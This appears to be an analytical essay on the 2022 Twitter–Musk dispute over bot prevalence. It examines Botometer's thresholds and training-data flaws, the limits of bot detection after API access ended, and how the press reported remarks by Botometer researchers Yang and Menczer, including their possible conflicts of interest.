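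This is a fair answer for some borderline cases. One of the 109 flagged accounts belonged to a local party branch that often used the "Tweet" button on Facebook and Instagram to share its posts on Twitter. Gallwitz and Kreil called this a normal way to tweet, whereas Cresci and colleagues objected that accounts that cross-post through apps should not be labelled human. But this disagreement over definitions does not explain the people who had tweeted once, or the 116 accounts with no visible automation. Researchers who were not trying to discredit the tool had similar experiences. Gallwitz and Kreil cite a study of tweets about masks in which researchers checked 500 accounts by hand and found no bots, while Botometer had flagged 29.

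Cresci and colleagues wrote that bot detection is "nowhere near to being a solved problem" and advised researchers to check some of Botometer's results by hand. They defended its use on the grounds that imperfect detectors have still helped platforms find and remove malicious accounts. That is a good reason to use such a tool to find suspicious accounts, but a detector that is useful for this can still give a badly wrong percentage of accounts that are bots.

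### Flaws in the training data

A group at MIT asked why bot detectors do so well in tests. According to Walsh's *Study finds bot detection software isn't as accurate as it seems*, the group had only wanted to separate people from bots for another project. They downloaded a data set from Indiana University's repository, ran an ordinary classifier on it and got 99% accuracy, which seemed suspiciously easy.

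Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, found that a single yes-or-no question could separate bots from humans in one popular data set with 98% accuracy. One such question was whether the account had used the word "earthquake". Researchers had found the humans in that set for an earlier project on natural disasters by looking for people tweeting about earthquakes. A classifier trained on these accounts could therefore learn how researchers had found the humans, which would not help it classify accounts from elsewhere.

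The group then trained classifiers on nine of the ten data sets and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each set. In six of the ten tests, balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on bots and on humans) was between 52% and 57%, where guessing would give 50%. The three best results, from 77% to 84%, involved sets that shared accounts or collection methods with the others.

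Hays and colleagues did not test Botometer itself, which uses many more features. But at least six of the ten data sets appear, in whole or in part, in Botometer's training data. Botometer's near-perfect results on held-back accounts from that collection are therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on a week of the Firehose.

Cresci and colleagues called the comparison between one-question classifiers and general detectors unfair, and said that earlier researchers had already reported most of these problems. They also argued that nobody could build an unbiased data set. Operators hide their bots and run them in groups with shared quirks, so researchers cannot draw a random sample of all bots. This is a reasonable defence of the people who collected the data, but it also means that nobody outside Twitter could be sure what share of the platform's bots Botometer caught, and the correction formula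 cannot be used without that number.

### Botometer after 2022

In 2023 Twitter, which Musk by then owned and would soon rename X, ended free data access for researchers, so Botometer could no longer fetch the recent tweets it needed. Its makers kept it online as Botometer X, an archive of scores calculated from data collected before June 2023. These scores do not reflect how an account behaves today.

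Cresci and colleagues wrote in the July 2025 version of their article that the change had made it much harder to collect new examples of bots and train new detectors. It did little to stop the people running bots, who can manage accounts directly from disposable or virtual phones. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers data on reasonable request, but Cresci and colleagues described the resulting programmes as far more limited than the old access.

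Bots were also changing. In September 2022, Varol thought that text generators and faked images were still some way from being a real threat. Less than three years later, Cresci and colleagues wrote that bots using AI were evading current detectors, citing 2023 work by Yang and Menczer among other evidence. A detector trained on repetitive spam has less evidence to use when a language model can write a different, fluent message for every post.

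In *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*, first published in 2023, Ferrara (2026) suggested using AI agents to generate test data and looking for signs of coordination across several platforms. That could help uncover organised campaigns, but it would not necessarily count bots. A study of the 2019 British election in Ferrara's earlier survey found that coordination and automation were largely unrelated, because people can coordinate without software and a bot can work alone.

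## What Menczer and Yang said, and how the press reported it

In May 2022, before Musk's experts used Botometer to calculate a bot percentage, Menczer and Yang jointly argued that a single percentage was the wrong thing to fight over. Yang answered reporters' questions about the countersuit in August, and Menczer gave his view to the Associated Press in October, once Musk owned Twitter.

### The article in The Conversation

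The joint article appeared in The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. Nieman Lab reprinted it as *How many bots are on Twitter?* on 24 May 2022, eleven days after Musk tweeted that the deal was on hold.

Yang and Menczer began by grouping fake accounts, spammers and malicious bots as "inauthentic accounts". They thought Twitter was counting roughly this group, but could not tell what Musk wanted to count. They wrote that Twitter put the share at less than 5% "of accounts", but did not mention that the figure covered only mDAU.

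They then explained why counting would not be easy even with an agreed definition. Some fake accounts use AI-generated faces that people cannot tell from photographs. Others look normal individually, and only their similarity suggests that a single operator controls them all. Operators also swap usernames, or post in bulk and then delete everything.

Accounts under shared control pose a different problem. People hack, buy and rent accounts, and some users give their login details to an organisation that posts on their behalf. Yang and Menczer called the result a "cyborg" account, run by both a person and a program. Twitter's private data could help with some of these problems, since internet addresses and phone numbers may link accounts run by the same operator. But that data can't settle whether an account that its real owner shares with a program should count as authentic. Yang and Menczer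 concluded that any dividing line between authentic and inauthentic accounts will inevitably produce mistakes.

Their second argument was that the percentage of bots is a poor measure of harm. They had built BotAmp, a companion to Botometer that compares automated activity in different conversations, and found more of it in talk about cryptocurrencies than in talk about cats. They wrote that it would therefore make little difference to individual users whether the overall share was 5% or 20%, because their experience depends on whom they follow and what they read about. Those were roughly the figures that Twitter and Musk were giving at the time. They also pointed out that people do much of the damage. In their research on Covid-19, they had found that verified, high-profile accounts openly spread misinformation.

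This is persuasive as an argument about harm, since one fake account that cheats a hundred people out of their savings does more damage than a thousand that nobody sees. But "little difference" is an overstatement, even for ordinary users. Exposure is uneven, so the average describes hardly anyone's experience, but a change in the average can still affect what people see. If the inauthentic share rose from 5% to 20% and the extra accounts kept to the same subjects, anyone following cryptocurrency would encounter several times as many fake accounts.

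Advertisers have a more direct use for a percentage. They want to know roughly how many real people their money reaches, according to SecurityWeek's *Musk Now Gets Chance to Defeat Twitter's Many Fake Accounts*, an October story from the Associated Press. If fake accounts see advertisements as often as people do, an advertiser who buys 1,000 views gets 950 human ones when 5% of users are fake and 800 when 20% are, so each human view costs about 19% more in the second case. Strictly, the advertiser needs the percentage of views that are fake, which differs from the percentage Musk and Twitter were arguing about, because an account that never loads an advertisement wastes none of the advertiser's budget.

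Investors also had reason to care, because the gap between 5% and 20% of Twitter's 217 million mDAU is about 33 million users. Investors who had sold Twitter shares or traded options on them between 13 May and 4 October 2022 later sued Musk. According to NERA's *Testifying on Securities Fraud in Twitter Acquisition*, they claimed that he had made false or misleading statements about bots to push the price down. The evidence that the percentage itself moved the price is weaker. Judge Breyer found no market reaction when Musk repeated his 20% figure in a tweet on 17 May, although Musk had already given it in public the day before.

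Twitter's own figure was also hard for investors to use. Ferrara, whom Musk had hired as an expert, told the Associated Press that mDAU "is literally a metric they invented" and that nobody could compare it with another service's numbers. An investor could at best follow Twitter's estimate from quarter to quarter and hope the reviewers' standards had not changed. The article's first argument therefore matters more to investors and advertisers than its second. They do need a number, and Yang and Menczer gave good reasons to think outsiders could not supply a reliable one.

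### Yang's interviews in August

The countersuit became public at the end of the first week of August. The following Monday, Yang told CNN reporter Duffy that he had not heard from Musk's team. "Elon Musk is really rich, right?" he said, adding that he had assumed Musk would pay people to build something more sophisticated. Yang explained that Botometer estimates how automated an account is, not whether it is fake or spam, or what its owner intends. Even automation can be unclear, he said, since a person may log in and tweet from an account that software normally runs.

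Two of Yang's remarks to CNN helped Musk. Yang said the Firehose leaves out bots that exist only to raise other users' follower counts, so a count based on it could be too low. He also thought private data, such as internet addresses and the time a user spends looking at the app, could make bots easier to identify. Musk's lawyers were asking the court for such data.

Yang gave Yahoo Finance an interview at about the same time. In the passages quoted in Techdirt's *Creator Of Botometer Goes On Media Tour*, he said that anyone who wants a percentage from Botometer has to choose a threshold, and that he did not know how Musk's team had chosen theirs. He said that "technically you can choose any threshold you want" and so get any result.

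The interviewer also raised the 2017 estimate that 9–15% of active English-language accounts were bots. Yang, who maintained Botometer, would not vouch for it as a current figure. He said that both Botometer and Twitter had changed since then, as Twitter had removed many bots and the people behind them had changed their behaviour in response.

Yang made his best-known remark in a BBC interview in mid-August. He explained that lowering the threshold from three to two would classify more accounts as bots. Because the countersuit gave no threshold, he said, Musk had "the freedom to do whatever he wants". He added, "So the number to me, it doesn't mean anything."

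Yang's words "to me" matter because he was describing what he could learn from the countersuit, which was very little without the threshold. Musk's experts might have set the threshold using hand-labelled accounts, as Yang's guide recommends, and the lawyers might have left this out as too technical for a court filing. Or the experts might have tried several thresholds and kept the one that gave the highest bot count. The countersuit is consistent with either. Yang had good grounds for saying that nobody should rely on the 33%, but neither he nor anyone else quoted in August showed that the threshold was arbitrary.

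There is some evidence that Musk's side checked accounts by hand at some stage. In *Twitter v. Elon Musk, et al*, an account of its work for Twitter's lawyers, the consultancy Analysis Group lists Christopher Bail of Duke University among the experts it supported. Bail criticised "manual and AI-based analyses" by an expert on the other side. But those analyses may have come after the countersuit, so they don't show how anyone arrived at the July figure.

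The phrase "some arbitrary threshold" comes from Botometer's website, where the tool's makers advised against counting every account above such a threshold as a bot and every account below it as a human, because few accounts are completely automated. This was general advice to users, not a comment about Musk, and Duffy quoted it that way. Techdirt also treated it as a warning about anyone who used the tool, but reported that Yang had said the words to CNN, when CNN had taken them from the website. Yang maintained Botometer and may well have written or approved the sentence.

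### Whose words they were

CNN, Techdirt and The Independent quoted Yang in August, but not Menczer. The Observatory on Social Media's *Annual Report 2022-2023* lists the May article as the centre's contribution to the debate about how common bots were, and does not mention the countersuit. Menczer may have agreed with everything Yang said, but it was Yang who told reporters that Musk's team had not been in touch, that the threshold was missing and that the number meant nothing to him.

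The mix-up is easy to understand, because Menczer and Yang can both be called Botometer's creator. In *Kai-Cheng Yang*, notes on a talk Yang gave at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Zuckerman (2023) wrote that the project began in Menczer's lab in 2014 and that Yang took it over in 2017. Zuckerman still introduced Yang as "the creator of Botometer". CNN called him one of the creators, while the BBC called him its "creator and maintainer".

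Yang's statement that he had not heard from Musk's team was true, but Musk did hire someone who knew Botometer well. Ferrara worked on the bot question for Musk over the summer. He had written *Botometer 101* with Yang and Menczer and had co-authored the 2017 estimate.

### What readers learned from the coverage

CNN's report gave the clearest account of the difference between bots and spam. Duffy explained that some bots post weather or news updates, and that a person may run a scam account by hand. Duffy also checked Botometer's current score for Musk instead of repeating Twitter's claim that the tool had labeled him a bot. The report was weaker on the threshold, because it included the website's warning but did not mention that Musk's lawyers had failed to give a threshold.

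The BBC focused on that omission. It also interviewed Michael Kearney, who had built another bot detector, Tweet Bot or Not. Kearney said the share of bots could be from less than 1% to 20%, depending on the definition. Techdirt quoted both men at length.

The Independent's *Elon Musk is detecting Twitter bots with a tool* also drew on the BBC interview and reproduced Yang's explanation of the threshold, but did not explain that bots and spam accounts differ. Its worse mistake was to apply "doesn't mean anything" to Botometer itself in the headline and opening sentence, although Yang had said this about the 33%. The article got it right two paragraphs later. A reader who stopped at the headline would have thought Yang had disowned his own tool, when he had objected to how Musk's side used it.

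Techdirt explained the most. It covered the threshold, the difference between bots and spam, and the narrower population in Twitter's filing, and brought together Yang's interviews with Yahoo Finance, CNN and the BBC. But it was openly hostile to Musk. It summed up Yang's message as "Musk is a fool", which Yang did not say in any of the passages it quoted, and it left out the two remarks that helped Musk. Its claim that the lawsuit had "nothing at all to do with bots or spam" was too strong, since much of Musk's case depended on the bot count.

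Other outlets led with Botometer's score for Musk's own account. Business Insider's *The app Elon Musk used to calculate the number of bots* (2022) put it in the headline and attributed the claim to Twitter's lawyers. Quinn (2022), in *Bot Researcher Doubts Elon Musk's Claims*, a summary for the news site Newser, stated it as fact in the line beneath the headline. The score shows readers that Botometer makes mistakes, but it does not explain the more serious objection to the 33% figure, which was that a share of likely bots is not a share of false or spam accounts.

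The press coverage included almost no reply from Musk's side. His lawyers did not immediately answer CNN's request for comment, so Duffy noted that they had called the analysis "constrained" in the countersuit. The Independent quoted an August tweet in which Musk said the deal should go ahead if Twitter explained how it sampled 100 accounts and confirmed they were real. That tweet was a challenge to Twitter and did not answer Yang's question about the threshold.

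### Menczer's view in October

The people who had done the bot count for Musk spoke publicly after he bought the company. In the Associated Press story of 28 October, Ferrara discussed his planned role as Musk's expert witness for the first time in public. His analysis and supporting documents ran to about 350 pages, but they were in confidential court filings and he could not disclose his conclusions.

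CounterAction, a firm that had worked with Ferrara, said that its report of 18 July had put the spam rate among monetizable accounts at no less than 10%, and possibly as high as 14.2%. Those figures are so close to the 10% and 14% in the countersuit that the lawyers probably took them from this work. They are about two to three times the 5.3% that Business Insider attributed to the same firm in early July. Trevor Davis, CounterAction's chief executive, told the Associated Press that data Twitter had withheld would probably have pushed the rate higher. In his quoted statement, he did not explain the earlier, lower figure.

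Menczer called precise bot counts "almost impossible" because every estimate rests on assumptions that can bias it. He said nobody knew exactly how bad the problem was, but guessed it was "not as bad as Musk said and not as good as Twitter claimed".

Menczer's guess put the true share between Twitter's figure and Musk's, but how far it contradicts Musk depends on which of Musk's numbers Menczer had in mind. If he meant the 20% from May, a true share of 12% would fit his guess, and so would the countersuit's claim of at least 10% of mDAU. If he meant the 10%, he was placing the true share between 5% and 10%. On either reading, assuming he was talking about mDAU, he thought Twitter's estimate was too low. He gave no calculation and called it a guess.

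### Menczer's consultation with Twitter

According to the Associated Press' *Correction* (2022), the first version of the story "erroneously reported" that Menczer was not working for any party to the fight over Twitter. Menczer said Twitter had consulted him about the issue earlier that year. The corrected text on SecurityWeek mentions the consultation and adds that he was speaking as an academic researcher, not as a consultant.

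Neither text states when Twitter consulted him, what it asked or whether it paid him. If the consultation took place before late May, that would affect how readers should take the article in The Conversation. The article's argument that the percentage "misses the point" suited Twitter, which wanted people to stop asking about it. But it was much less helpful to the company that Yang and Menczer also reminded readers the true number could be higher than Twitter's estimate.

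The Associated Press was right to correct the story, because readers were entitled to know about the consultation. Saying that Menczer spoke as an academic told them in what role he gave his opinion, but it did not remove his business relationship with Twitter. He also had other connections to the dispute. His centre ran the tool that Musk's experts had used, and he had written papers with Ferrara, the other bot researcher in the story. The corrected version mentions neither fact. It also attributes the 9–15% estimate to a group led by Ferrara, without saying that Menczer was a co-author.

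Menczer had also publicly criticised Musk over Twitter's content rules. The Observatory on Social Media lists an article by Menczer alone, also in The Conversation, with a title that begins "Elon Musk is wrong". He defended the rules as a protection against bots and other manipulation. This suggests that he disagreed with Musk about how to run Twitter, whether or not the company was consulting him.

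On the other hand, Twitter and the researchers who made the 2017 estimate had not always been on good terms. Soon after they published it, Twitter complained in a blog post that outside research of this kind was "often inaccurate and methodologically flawed". In October Menczer told a news agency that the company's figure was probably too low. He risked little by then, since the lawsuit was over and Twitter had a new owner, but one would not expect a spokesman for the old management to say this.

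The consultation matters a good deal for his guess about the true share, which rests on his judgement. It matters less for the technical objections to the 33%, because anyone can check that the countersuit gives no threshold and that Botometer does not measure spam. Musk's own expert, Ferrara, also co-wrote *Botometer 101*, which warns that results depend on the threshold.

Yang may also have taken part in the case. Zuckerman wrote that Yang "ended up testifying" and argued that Musk was misinterpreting the tool's results. The Network Science Institute at Northeastern University, where Yang went next, describes him as the social bot expert in the "trial" between Twitter and Musk, but does not say which side he worked for. The Delaware case never reached trial, but Yang might have answered lawyers' questions under oath or written an expert report.

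Neither Yang nor Menczer is among the experts that two consultancies say they supported for Twitter. Analysis Group names Matthew Cutts, Google's former head of webspam, who gave an opinion on how Twitter identified and counted false or spam accounts. Cornerstone Research's *In Re Twitter Inc. v. Elon Musk et al* names Justin McCrary of Columbia Law School, who dealt with the sampling. These lists cover only the experts each firm assisted, so they do not rule out a role for Yang. If he already had one when he spoke to CNN and the BBC, their audiences should have been told, for the same reason the Associated Press had to correct its story about Menczer.
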